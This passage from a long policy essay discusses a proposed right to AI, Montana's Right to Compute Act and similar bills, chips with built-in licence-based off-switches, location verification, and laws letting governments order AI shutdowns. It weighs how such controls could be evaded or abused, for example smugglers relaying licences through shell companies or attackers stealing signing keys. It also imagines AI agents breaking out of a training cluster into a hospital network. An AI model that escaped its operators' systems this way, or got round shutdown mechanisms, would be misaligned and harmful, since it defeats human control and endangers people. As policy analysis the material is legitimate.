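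### Who gains from a right to AI

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, thinks OpenAI's April paper is advertising in the form of policy. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, points out that the paper's Right to AI section asks governments to support, and even subsidise, access to models, and then turns to expanding the energy supply that AI needs. The people the paper describes as left behind often live near the data centres and power plants, and bear the burden of them. Salvaggio's suspicion is easy to understand, because Sam Altman told an infrastructure conference in March 2026 that people would buy intelligence "from us on a meter", as they buy electricity or water, according to Blaze Media's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter*.

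Salvaggio also compares the paper with OpenAI's lobbying. California's SB 1047 would have set up CalCompute, a public compute program that would give people access to AI without OpenAI. OpenAI urged the governor to veto the bill. Salvaggio admits that the company may have objected to other parts of it, or to regulation by a state, rather than to public compute. SB 53 later revived CalCompute, but OpenAI's June 2026 agenda praises SB 53 only for its safety reporting and doesn't mention CalCompute.

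Lehane's six parts contain similar advantages for OpenAI. He wants faster planning approval for data centres and more government purchasing from newer AI companies instead of long-standing contractors. His rules on choice would stop large platforms from favouring their own AI, which would help OpenAI compete with Google and Microsoft. But some of these rules would hurt OpenAI. For example, letting users move their whole history to another assistant would make it easier to leave ChatGPT.

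Gardels accepts that people should suspect a technology company's proposals of serving the company, but thinks these deserve attention because public institutions have proposed so little. In *People-first policy ideas*, Vincent argues that training people to use AI would also give them more power over the companies, which OpenAI may not have intended, because they would learn to choose between products and understand how their own data feeds into models.

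Both replies are reasonable, but neither removes the conflict of interest. A well-designed right could remove much of it. Farmers gain when the state feeds people, which is a good reason to buy the food through open tenders, but few would call it a reason to let anyone go hungry. A government could likewise define the minimum by what the assistant can do, let open-weight models and public suppliers compete, and pay the lowest price that meets the standard. If OpenAI supported a right on those terms, Salvaggio's charge would be much weaker. On the evidence so far, he is right to doubt the company's commitment.

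### Pressure on older rights

A right to AI can harm older rights, such as the right to education, by giving governments a cheap substitute. Lamentillo's student with no chemistry teacher is better off with an AI tutor than with nothing. But at the €139 per student that Estonia first budgeted, AI for a class of 25 costs about €3,500 a year, a small fraction of a teacher's salary. If the government can claim that an AI tutor satisfies the student's right to education, it has less reason to hire a teacher.

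Existing law offers some protection, because the Covenant's committee requires states to justify any deliberate step backwards. A government that dismissed teachers because it had bought chatbots would have to defend the decision, but one that never hired the teachers would be much harder to challenge. A right to AI could include a rule that access to AI does not count towards the state's duties on education or health, but none of the four versions does.

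Supplying AI may also interfere with other rights. In December 2026 the environmental law group ClientEarth and the Dutch agency Leitmotiv complained about OpenAI's emissions to the UN Human Rights Council's independent experts. In *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue*, Nowak and van Veen (2026), who brought the complaint, cite Leitmotiv's estimate that the company could add about 116 million tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2026 and 2030, more than Norway and Ireland together emit in a year. They argue that climate change threatens food, water and livelihoods. The experts cannot punish OpenAI, but the complainants hope they will send a formal letter asking the company to explain itself, which might help in later court cases, according to ITPro's *Lawyers challenge OpenAI with complaint to the UN Human Rights Council*.

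The comparison is between five years of emissions and one year of the two countries' emissions. Spread over five years and a billion users, the estimate comes to about 23 kilograms per user a year, or roughly half a percent of what the average person on Earth emits. That seems too little to justify rejecting a right to basic AI, particularly as light use by ordinary people is probably a small part of the total. The complaint is a stronger objection to the compute part of Lehane's proposal, which would have governments speed up construction without asking companies to disclose their emissions.

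Some people also fear that adding rights makes all of them seem less serious. The UN General Assembly recognised a right to water and sanitation in 2010 and one to a healthy environment in 2022, and it is hard to name an older right that people took less seriously as a result. But people have always needed water, whereas nobody needed a chatbot before 2022. A right that depends on the state of technology could quickly look dated, as a right to a horse would have in Cerf's example.

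### Dangerous models

Lehane excludes the most advanced systems from the right to AI, so a government could restrict a dangerous one without violating that right. Other rights have similar limits. A right to medicine, for example, need not include a right to buy morphine over the counter. Article 4 of the Covenant allows limits that are set by law and promote the general welfare, and keeping tools for designing pathogens away from the public would surely qualify.

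Lehane's proposed right includes AI that keeps improving, so the free tools of one year will resemble the frontier models of a year or two before. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release in 2027 and the guaranteed minimum stays two years behind the frontier. By 2029 the state would owe everyone a model of similar ability, even if no one had found a defence against its misuse. The law would need to exclude specific abilities for as long as they remain dangerous, instead of excluding the newest models.

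OpenAI's ambitions have grown since Lehane wrote. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) want to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" that people can use as much as they need. They also call for an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary. These aims are compatible in principle, because a government could hold back new models while letting everyone use existing ones, but they would conflict if a model everyone already had turned out to be dangerous.

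In that case a right to AI could slow the response. Anthropic switched off access to its most advanced models in June 2026 on the US government's instructions. If its customers had had a human right to those models, some would have gone to court, and the government would have had to show that the shutdown was necessary and no wider than it had to be. That is a valuable check on a government that wants to silence its critics by taking away their tools, but in a real emergency the delay could do great harm. In other fields, courts already let officials act first and then review the decision within days. A right to AI would need the same exception.

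### Doing without AI

Many people do not want AI in their lives, and some of them see a right to AI as a threat. The usual answer is that nobody has to exercise a right, just as the right to marry does not oblige anyone to marry. Lamentillo's version explicitly includes a right to opt out and to reach a human in health care, finance and justice. Lehane's version does not include this right, and he wants local, state and federal agencies to adopt AI without discussing citizens who would rather deal with a person.

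People may lose the option to refuse AI if nearly everyone else uses it. By Chen's standard, access becomes a right once people cannot take part in society without it, and by then those who refuse AI are excluded too. Banks closed many branches once most customers had moved online, though they never forbade anyone to use one. A universal right to AI would give public offices a similar excuse, because they could assume that everyone who wrote to them had an assistant to do it.

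European law protects part of what objectors want. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can generally refuse purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, and where exceptions apply they can usually still ask for a human to step in. This covers an automated loan refusal but not a school that teaches through a chatbot or an employer who expects staff to use one. To protect people who want to do without AI, the state would have to keep enough trained staff at counters and on telephones, even for services that most people now use in other ways. A country that guaranteed both a right to AI and a right to do without it would have to pay for the AI and the staff, and the staff would probably cost more.

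## Laws that protect a right to compute

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 limits how far the state and its local governments may restrict computing that people already own or use. This is a negative right, so it does not entitle anyone to a chip or an AI subscription.

### What Montana's act protects

Governor Greg Gianforte signed the act on April 16, 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Its sponsor, state senator Daniel Zolnikov, had won a similar law for Bitcoin miners in 2023.

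The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers government actions that restrict people's ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes". Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and analogue tools, so the act applies to pocket calculators as well as data centres. Government actions include the laws, rules, permits, tests and administrative practices of the state, its agencies, counties and cities.

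Any such restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Lawyers call this test strict scrutiny, and it is the hardest one that American courts apply. The government must show three things:

- It is protecting the public from something very serious. The act gives four examples of a compelling interest: making sure that AI-controlled infrastructure has a risk policy, tackling fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centres. Other interests can also qualify.
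- The restriction is necessary, and no milder measure would work.
- The restriction covers no more than it has to.

Courts usually uphold a business regulation if it is rationally connected to a legitimate aim, and the challenger has to prove that it isn't. Montana's act puts the burden on the government instead. This could affect redistribution as well as safety rules. If Montana made owners give the public a tenth of their chip time, the owners could challenge that requirement under the act. They would find it harder to challenge a tax. The bill listed fees among the restrictions, but legislators removed the word before passing it.

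The act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or override it with a more specific law. It restrains agencies and cities more reliably than it restrains the legislature. The legislature also declared that the Montana constitution's protections for property and expression already include a right to own and use computers. If the state's courts agreed, the right would bind the legislature too, but they do not have to agree.

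### The shutdown duty that did not survive

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) required an off-switch for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Operators had to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. They also had to test a plan for running the facility without AI, and review it every year.

Zolnikov himself requested the committee amendment that removed these duties, as the Montana Legislature's marked-up copy of the bill shows. The enacted law requires the operator only to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. The operator can write the policy after the system is running. The act sets no penalty and does not require anyone to test the policy.

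The duty applies only to AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define. It excludes cybersecurity tools, as well as chatbots whose terms of use ban unlawful content.

Some supporters still describe the original version of Montana's law. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, says in *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) that the law requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual risk review. It cites these requirements as evidence that the law balances innovation with safety, but neither is in the enacted text.

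### The model bill and its promoters

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model laws for state legislators, publishes a *Right to Compute Act* that is nearly identical to Montana's act but leaves out the duty to write a risk policy for AI-controlled infrastructure. A state that adopted the model unchanged would therefore protect computing without adding any safety duty. The model still lists enforcing such a policy as a compelling interest, in words that Zolnikov's amendment added to Montana's bill. This suggests that the published model was probably copied from Montana's amended text, although people often describe Montana's law as a copy of the model.

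ALEC's (2026) toolkit for state legislators includes the bill in its first step. Other supporters include the campaign group Americans for Prosperity, the technology trade association NetChoice and the libertarian Reason Foundation. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault credit the Frontier Institute with getting Montana's law passed. Both work for the Abundance Institute, which promotes similar bills elsewhere.

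These groups want to stop states from requiring permission to build or use AI. Barkley and Chinault object to California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have regulated models by scale, and to Colorado's AI law, which they think burdens small businesses. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) adds that a right to compute would attract entrepreneurs and investors. Montana's law is too recent to show whether it does.

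Legislators in at least three other states have introduced similar measures.

| State | Measure | Latest recorded position |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | Statute (SB 212) | In force since April 2025 |
| New Hampshire | Constitutional amendment (CACR 6) | House rejected it in January 2026 |
| New Hampshire | Statute (HB 1124) | House passed it in March 2026; Senate sent it for further study in May |
| Ohio | Statute (HB 392) | House committee approved an amended version in June 2026; no vote by the full House as of August |
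| South Carolina | Statute (H. 4657) | In a House committee in March 2026 |

New Hampshire's bill passed the House easily, with a 15–0 committee vote and a voice vote in the full chamber, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026). But Cornerstone Action's *HB1124* (2026) reports that members of the public who submitted testimony opposed it by 96 to 11. People who submit testimony are rarely typical voters, but the count suggests that the bill was less popular than the committee's vote implied. The Senate decided to study the bill, which ended its chances for the year, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as not having become law.

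The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* differs from Montana's in two important ways. It would bind state agencies and local governments but expressly exempt the legislature. It would also require operators of AI-controlled infrastructure to put a risk policy into practice, whereas Montana requires them only to develop one.

### A halt order in court

Suppose a company in Montana is using 10,000 chips, as in the introduction's example, for a planned 100 days of model training. On day 60, AI agents break out of the company's systems and into a hospital's network. A state agency orders the company to stop all training for 90 days, and the company sues.

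The Right to Compute Act does not give the agency power to issue the order, so that power must come from another law. If a general emergency law provides it, the company then has to show that the Right to Compute Act applies. The act's definition of government actions includes policies and administrative practices but does not mention one-off orders. A court would probably apply the act to them anyway, since an agency could otherwise avoid it by issuing orders one at a time.

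The act protects only lawful uses. Breaking into a hospital's network is a crime, but training a model is not, so it matters whether the agents attacked the hospital as part of the training run or during a separate test. The company may also have to show that the order infringes its rights to both property and free expression, because the act joins them with "and". Infringement of property rights is easier to show, since the order stops the company from using its own chips. A federal appeals court held in Junger v. Daley (2000) that the US Constitution protects computer source code as speech, but adjusting a model's weights is less obviously expression.

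If the company gets this far, the state has to justify the order. Protecting a hospital from further attacks would almost certainly be a compelling interest, even though it is not among the act's examples. The harder question is whether the state needs to stop all training for 90 days, which depends on facts like these:

| Question | Answer that helps the state | Answer that helps the company |
|---|---|---|
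| When is the model dangerous? | During training, because agents can reach outside systems | Only after release |
| What caused the break-in? | Nobody knows, or the agents have tried again | A faulty setting that the company has fixed |
| Would a milder measure work? | The company cannot reliably isolate the agents | Disconnecting the cluster from the internet would be enough |
| What does the order cover? | This training run | Every large training run in the state |
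| How long does it last? | A few days, followed by a review | 90 days, whatever inspectors find |

At $2 per chip-hour, leaving the chips idle costs $480,000 a day. A three-day halt would cost about $1.4 million, and a 90-day halt about $43 million, nearly as much as the $48 million for the whole run. The company could save the partly trained model and resume training later. A court would probably uphold the three-day halt if the state had good evidence of continuing danger, but would probably strike down the 90-day halt if disconnecting the cluster would have protected the hospital.

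Most of the evidence would be in the company's logs. If the agency cannot see them, it may be unable to prove that the halt is necessary, so a company could strengthen its case by cooperating slowly. Incident reporting and inspection powers would therefore make a halt order much easier to defend. The full case could last longer than the order, so the most important ruling may be the judge's early decision on whether the company can resume training while the case continues. The act has no special procedure for emergencies.

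### How federal law would override the state rule

The result would be different if the order came from the federal government. Montana's act binds only state and local government and confirms that it does not displace federal law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make some AI companies maintain the ability to stop their models. If Congress passed it, a company in Montana could not refuse to comply by citing its right to compute, though it could still argue that the federal order violated the US Constitution. Congress generally cannot force state officials to carry out a federal programme, so federal agencies and courts would have to enforce the order themselves.

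Congress could also make the state right less important by restricting what states regulate. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft that would, for three years, block state laws on how developers build AI models but leave state rules on the use of AI in place. If it blocked state orders to halt training, Montana's act would add little protection in cases like the one above. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the related FRONTIER Act to override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. States could then keep tougher rules, and companies would have more reason to want a state right to compute.

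### Speech, property and overreach

Keith Ammon, who sponsored New Hampshire's bill, compares computing to speech. He argues that the government needs a very good reason to control how people combine letters, and should need an equally good one to control how they combine logic gates, the basic components of a computer (Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to Compute’ Bill Passes House While Proposed Data Center Precautions Flop*). The analogy works for someone who writes or publishes a program, but it is weaker for a running system that can break into a hospital's network, because the danger comes from what the system does rather than from any idea it expresses.

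The argument about overreach is better. Barkley and Chinault imagine a family that needs special approval to run a powerful AI system at home. They admit that SB 1047 was aimed at the largest developers, but fear that it would have set a precedent for regulating smaller machines. This fear has some basis, because a threshold fixed in FLOP covers more people as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computation halved every year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million in five years, which many universities and smaller companies could afford. A legislature could avoid this by raising the threshold regularly, but it might forget or choose not to.

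ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* argues that making the government justify its rules would focus regulators on real threats and illegal conduct instead of the technology. That seems right for most uses of computing, since a state can punish fraud without licensing computers. But punishing harm afterwards is not enough if the harm is catastrophic or if nobody can recall the model that caused it. These laws also give no protection from the federal government, whose officials Winter and Bullock accused of misusing emergency powers against Anthropic.

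### Who benefits, and what delay costs

Critics quoted in Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* warn that the laws could mainly benefit large corporations, because they make it harder for states and local governments to regulate AI projects. The laws give households and data centre owners the same right, but governments rarely try to restrict a household's laptop. A data centre owner has far more to protect and can afford to sue.

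This could matter soonest in local planning. Business NH Magazine reported in March 2026 that at least ten states besides New Hampshire were considering pauses on new data centres. Montana's act lets local governments deal with common-law nuisances, such as excessive noise. Higher electricity bills are not that kind of nuisance, so a county that paused construction because of them might have to meet the full test. But the data centre's owner would first have to persuade a court that limiting construction also limits computing. Polaski (2026), in *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI*, describes such disputes as part of a wider effort by state legislators to take these decisions away from local governments.

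The more serious drawback is delay in an emergency. Officials who expect to lose in court may wait for better evidence, which is scarce at first when AI fails in a new way. Supporters can answer that strict scrutiny still allows urgent action to save lives, and the three-day halt above would probably be upheld. But officials would have to be confident of that before they acted.

A legislature could reduce the risk by letting officials halt a system for, say, 72 hours on reasonable suspicion, and requiring the full test only to extend the order. In the example, that would limit the cost of a mistaken halt to about $1.4 million, which the state could agree to repay. Neither Montana's act nor ALEC's model includes such an exception.

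## Off-switches built into AI chips

Even a halt order that survives in court works only if whoever has the chips obeys it, which a company usually will but a thief or smuggler will not. Some engineers therefore want to build an off-switch into each chip, so that the chip needs regular permission to run and stops when the permission runs out.

### Licences that expire

Sastry and colleagues described a simple version in 2024. A small processor on the chip would hold a digital licence, which a regulator would renew periodically. If the licence expired or was false, the chip would slow down or stop.

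*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a much more detailed design. Petrie had earlier proposed a licence enforced by firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip's hardware. That would be the fastest kind of off-switch to introduce, because it uses security features that chips already have, but a skilled attacker with physical access might need to defeat only one component. The newer design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block independently checks for permission and controls a small piece of essential circuitry, such as a part that adds numbers or routes data.

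The blocks work like the dead man's switch on a train, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go. Petrie chose this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. To renew its permission, a chip goes through five steps:

1. Each security block generates a fresh random number, called a nonce.
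2. The chip sends the nonces to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs each nonce with a private key. The signed nonce is the licence.
4. Each block checks its licence against a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.

The chip needs only the public key to check a signature, and only the holder of the private key can produce one, so the chip contains no secret that a thief could extract and use to forge licences. Old licences can't be reused, because each is valid for only one nonce and the block generates a new nonce every time. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier licence is less than one in 10^25 on Petrie's assumptions, even after five years of renewals for a million chips.

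A block subtracts one from its allowance for every operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the circuitry it controls, so the chip can no longer compute correctly. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip that someone unplugs and carries away needs a new licence to work again.

These rules have awkward effects. The blocks count operations rather than hours, so a licence for seven days of full use would last two weeks on a chip that is busy half the time. After a power cut, a data centre would need new licences for all its chips before it could restart.

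### What exists and what is only a design

Petrie does not report manufacturing or simulating a chip, but he does show that the parts are small. Other engineers have designed a signature-checking circuit with fewer than 9,000 logic gates and a random number generator with about 70 transistors. Petrie estimates that a whole security block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

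Adding thousands of blocks could make a chip less reliable, even if each block is small. Petrie accepts that the extra blocks could complicate the chip's layout and that faulty ones could stop legitimate work. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, and one failure were enough to spoil the chip's results, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1% chance of failure. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would then contain about 100 bad ones. Designers could reduce this risk with spare circuits, but those circuits must not give attackers a way round the blocks.

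The goal is to prevent anyone from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret private project with a $1 billion budget, though he would like the design to withstand a state as well. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the working circuits next to them, and repeat this on every other chip. Petrie also suggests putting several types of block on each chip, including some that do not rely on cryptography, so that one flaw would not unlock everything. This is plausible, but independent experts need to test it by trying to break a real chip. A state involved in making the chips could also tamper with them at the factory, so Petrie wants auditors to take apart a sample of finished ones.

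### Knowing where a chip is

Location verification, a different technology, is much further along. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times its reply, which also proves the chip's identity. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy.

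The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill of the same name, says that location verification is accurate to about 50 miles, that it needs only a software update, and that prototypes already work on H100s. Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

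| | Location verification | Embedded off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate where a chip is | Stop a chip that has no current licence |
| Change needed | Software update | New chip design |
| Effect of taking the chip offline | Officials lose track of it, but it still works | It stops when its allowance runs out, unless someone delivers new licences another way |
| Stage | Prototypes, with one commercial tool in use | Design on paper |

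### The Chip Security Act

The main American bill on chip hardware is the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act*, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. It did not mention kill switches, but it told the Commerce Department to study further measures, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and to require any it found appropriate. The department could have introduced an off-switch through that provision. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a critique from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, noted that such measures might include slowing a chip down or fitting a kill switch.

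Two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text, added a clause about kill switches. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a version of the bill in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

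The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that shows whether exported chips have reached forbidden destinations. This could be a timed signal, a regular inspection or a declaration by an American company that still controls the chips. The rules would cover only products for AI data centres and would exempt chips in the United States. The amendment drops the study of ways to modify stolen chips.

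The act does not ban kill switches, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims that it "explicitly forbids" them. The relevant clause says only that nothing in the act may be read as directing the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch". The clause does not stop Nvidia from building one, and the department keeps its other powers to enforce export controls. If officials tried to use the act to require an off-switch, a court might well decide that Congress had not intended this.

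By November the Senate's version of the defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on December 4, 2026 that congressional leaders had cleared the act for the final bill with minimal changes. The act was not yet law, and because Congress had not released the final bill, the public could not check whether the kill-switch clause had survived. The act's prospects were good, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

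### Nvidia's position

Nvidia set out its objections to off-switches in August 2025, after China's internet regulator claimed that the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, had a backdoor. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It points out that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems use these GPUs. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, Nvidia also cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read private messages. The government abandoned it after fierce opposition.

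Nvidia has since changed its position on tracking. In December 2025 it announced optional software for monitoring chips. In March 2026 its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would make its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that Nvidia had long resisted tighter export controls.

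None of this gives Nvidia a way to disable a chip. When it announced the monitoring software, the company said that neither it nor any "remote actor" could switch off its GPUs, as quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*.

Nvidia's argument is strongest against a secret mechanism. A licence system that the manufacturer publishes and the buyer knows about would not be a backdoor in that sense, though it would be a kill switch. The Clipper Chip is a poor comparison for location software, which needs no new hardware and cannot read anyone's data. It is more like an embedded off-switch, which would need new hardware and a key held by an outsider, although that key could not be used to read data either. A law could exempt hospital scanners by covering only data-centre chips, but hospitals may also depend on software that runs in data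 centres.

### How long the rollout would take

In the introduction's rollout example, every new chip has an off-switch, nobody scraps the old ones and the stock doubles each year. More generally, if total computing power starts at S and grows by a factor of g each year, the total after t years is S × g^t, and S of it lacks the switch. So

covered share = 1 − g^(−t).

If computing power doubles every year, g is 2. Luke Emberson and David Owen, whom Petrie cites, found that the computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months, which makes g about 2.3. The tripling that Epoch AI estimated for all AI chips in 2025 makes g equal to 3.

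| Yearly growth | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 2.3 | 56% | 81% | 92% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 96% |

The table's years start when the first chips with switches go on sale. Petrie says new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture. If it takes three years, the figures in the first column apply four years after a government decides to act, and those in the last column apply after six years.

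Meanwhile, manufacturers would keep selling chips without the switch. Epoch AI counted about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If that stock doubled every year, there would be 120 million without a switch after three years, and if it tripled every year, there would be 405 million. Faster growth would increase the share of computing power with a switch but also leave more computing power without one. The 10,000-chip training run from the introduction would need less than 0.01% of even the smaller stock.

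If a large share of AI chips had off-switches, that would be enough to slow the AI industry as a whole, but it would not prevent one secret project from using older chips without them. If those older chips lasted five years, the last of them would wear out about eight years after the decision to require switches. They could last longer, because someone who wanted to avoid the switch would take good care of them.

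The formula also holds only if every manufacturer takes part. If chips with switches made up only 80% of new computing power, the covered share after three years of doubling would be 70% instead of 87.5%. Anyone trying to avoid the switch would buy from the manufacturers that didn't take part.

Petrie's firmware licence could shorten the wait, because it needs no new hardware on chips that already have suitable security features. It might also work on some chips already in use, but their owners would have to install the update, and owners with something to hide would not install it.

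### What the switch does for stolen and smuggled chips

The best argument for an embedded off-switch is that it works on chips that nobody can find or retrieve. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024, enough for 14 clusters of 10,000 chips each. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some chips had been diverted there, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. American officials might learn from location verification that a shipment has gone missing, but they can't seize chips in Shenzhen. With embedded switches, they could make the chips useless by refusing to issue new licences. If buyers knew this, smugglers would find it hard to sell the chips.

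An off-switch works only if the authoriser knows which chips to refuse. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smugglers often use a shell company in a country such as Malaysia to import chips legally and then send them on to China. Under Petrie's design, the shell company could keep requesting licences and forward them to the chips' new location. The authoriser would need inspections or location verification to catch this, so an off-switch works much better with location verification than alone.

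The switch is less useful in an emergency. If a licence covers seven days of full use, a chip may keep running for almost a week after the authoriser stops issuing licences. An order to a cooperative company would stop the chips much sooner. Licences could last only an hour, but any network failure longer than an hour would then stop legitimate work. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to restore a lost connection.

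### The power of the key holder

Whoever can stop a smuggler's chips by refusing a licence can do the same to anyone else. A government could use this power against a company that criticises it, or against an ally during a trade dispute. If the US Department of War had held the licensing key during its contract dispute with Anthropic, it could have refused to renew the licences for the chips that Anthropic uses, and those chips might have stopped working before a judge heard the case.

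The power would grow if licences became more specific. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular model weights or approved tasks. A regulator could then stop one dangerous model without closing the data centre, an improvement on an ordinary off-switch. But a government that controlled such licences could also decide which models its citizens may run. Petrie treats the question of who should authorise chips as outside the scope of his paper, though he mentions national regulators and groups of countries under an agreement.

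Attackers are a separate danger. Because the chips stop by default, an attacker could shut them down without breaking into them, either by destroying every copy of the signing key or by cutting off the authoriser for longer than the allowances last. At $2 per chip-hour, one idle day for 15 million H100-equivalents would cost $720 million in lost rent, and the harm to people who depend on the services could be much greater. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the keys in different places and planning for delivery of licences by satellite or courier.

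If an attacker stole the private key, they could issue unlimited licences. The public key is a permanent part of the circuit, so the authoriser could not replace it on chips already sold. Petrie recommends different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from one theft.

### Sharing the keys

Petrie also suggests dividing control of the keys among several independent parties, so that a licence is valid only if enough of them sign it. This helps against theft, but it can make abuse easier, because with a dead man's switch the abuser only has to refuse to sign.

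| Signatures needed to renew | Keys a thief would need | Holders who could stop the chips by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures on every licence means a thief has to steal five keys, but it also lets any one holder shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, all five holders must agree to a shutdown, but a thief who steals a single key can sign licences. Requiring three signatures is a reasonable compromise, provided that the holders are independent. A regulator, a ministry and an agency that answer to the same president would effectively be a single holder.

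### Leaving chips on by default

The opposite approach lets chips run unless they receive a signed order to stop. A law could require four of the five key holders to sign the order, which would make abuse difficult. Losing the keys or the network connection would leave the chips running, so such an accident could not shut down a hospital's software.

But a smuggler could keep the chips offline, which is why Petrie rejected off signals. A default-on switch would therefore do very little against stolen chips, which are the best reason for building a switch into the hardware. It would be effective mainly in data centres that stay connected, and most of their owners would obey a legal order anyway. It could still help if an owner refused or had lost control of its systems.

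A better compromise may be to keep Petrie's design but issue long licences. A data centre that passes an inspection could receive six months' allowance at a time. A thief could not use the remaining time, because chips lose their allowance when unplugged. A government that wanted to punish a company by withholding licences would usually have to wait months, which would give the company time to go to court. However, the switch could no longer stop a running data centre quickly. The owner would also still depend on the authoriser after a power cut, so the law would need to guarantee prompt replacement licences.

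### Would buyers accept it?

Foreign buyers might choose chips without an American off-switch. China's complaint about the H20 shows that even an alleged kill switch can cause trouble for a supplier. According to The Business Times, the strongest argument against tighter export controls is that shutting Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese rival Huawei a protected home market. An off-switch could also help Huawei in countries that can still buy from both companies, since Huawei could advertise that Washington can't switch off its chips.

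Trade associations have made this objection even to tracking. The June amendment would let the Commerce Department waive the tracking rules if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. Supporters of tracking reply that it would let the United States export more chips, because officials would have less reason to fear smuggling. Off-switches could have the same effect, and a country that would otherwise get no advanced chips might well accept chips with a switch, though a country that can already buy them without one would gain nothing by agreeing to it.

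Giving foreign governments some of the keys would only partly reassure them. If France held one of five keys, it could protect its data centres only if it and friendly key-holders had enough signatures to renew licences without American approval. The United States could then no longer stop chips in France by itself.

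## Laws that let a government order an AI shutdown

Most leading AI models run in data centres whose owners would obey a lawful order to stop. A government could therefore get much of what a chip-level off-switch offers by passing a law. The law would have to settle who can receive an order, what must happen first, and how to limit the harm to people who depend on the system. American and British legislators proposed such laws in 2026. The American bill targets companies that sell access to very expensive models, while the British proposal would also have let a minister shut down whole data centres.

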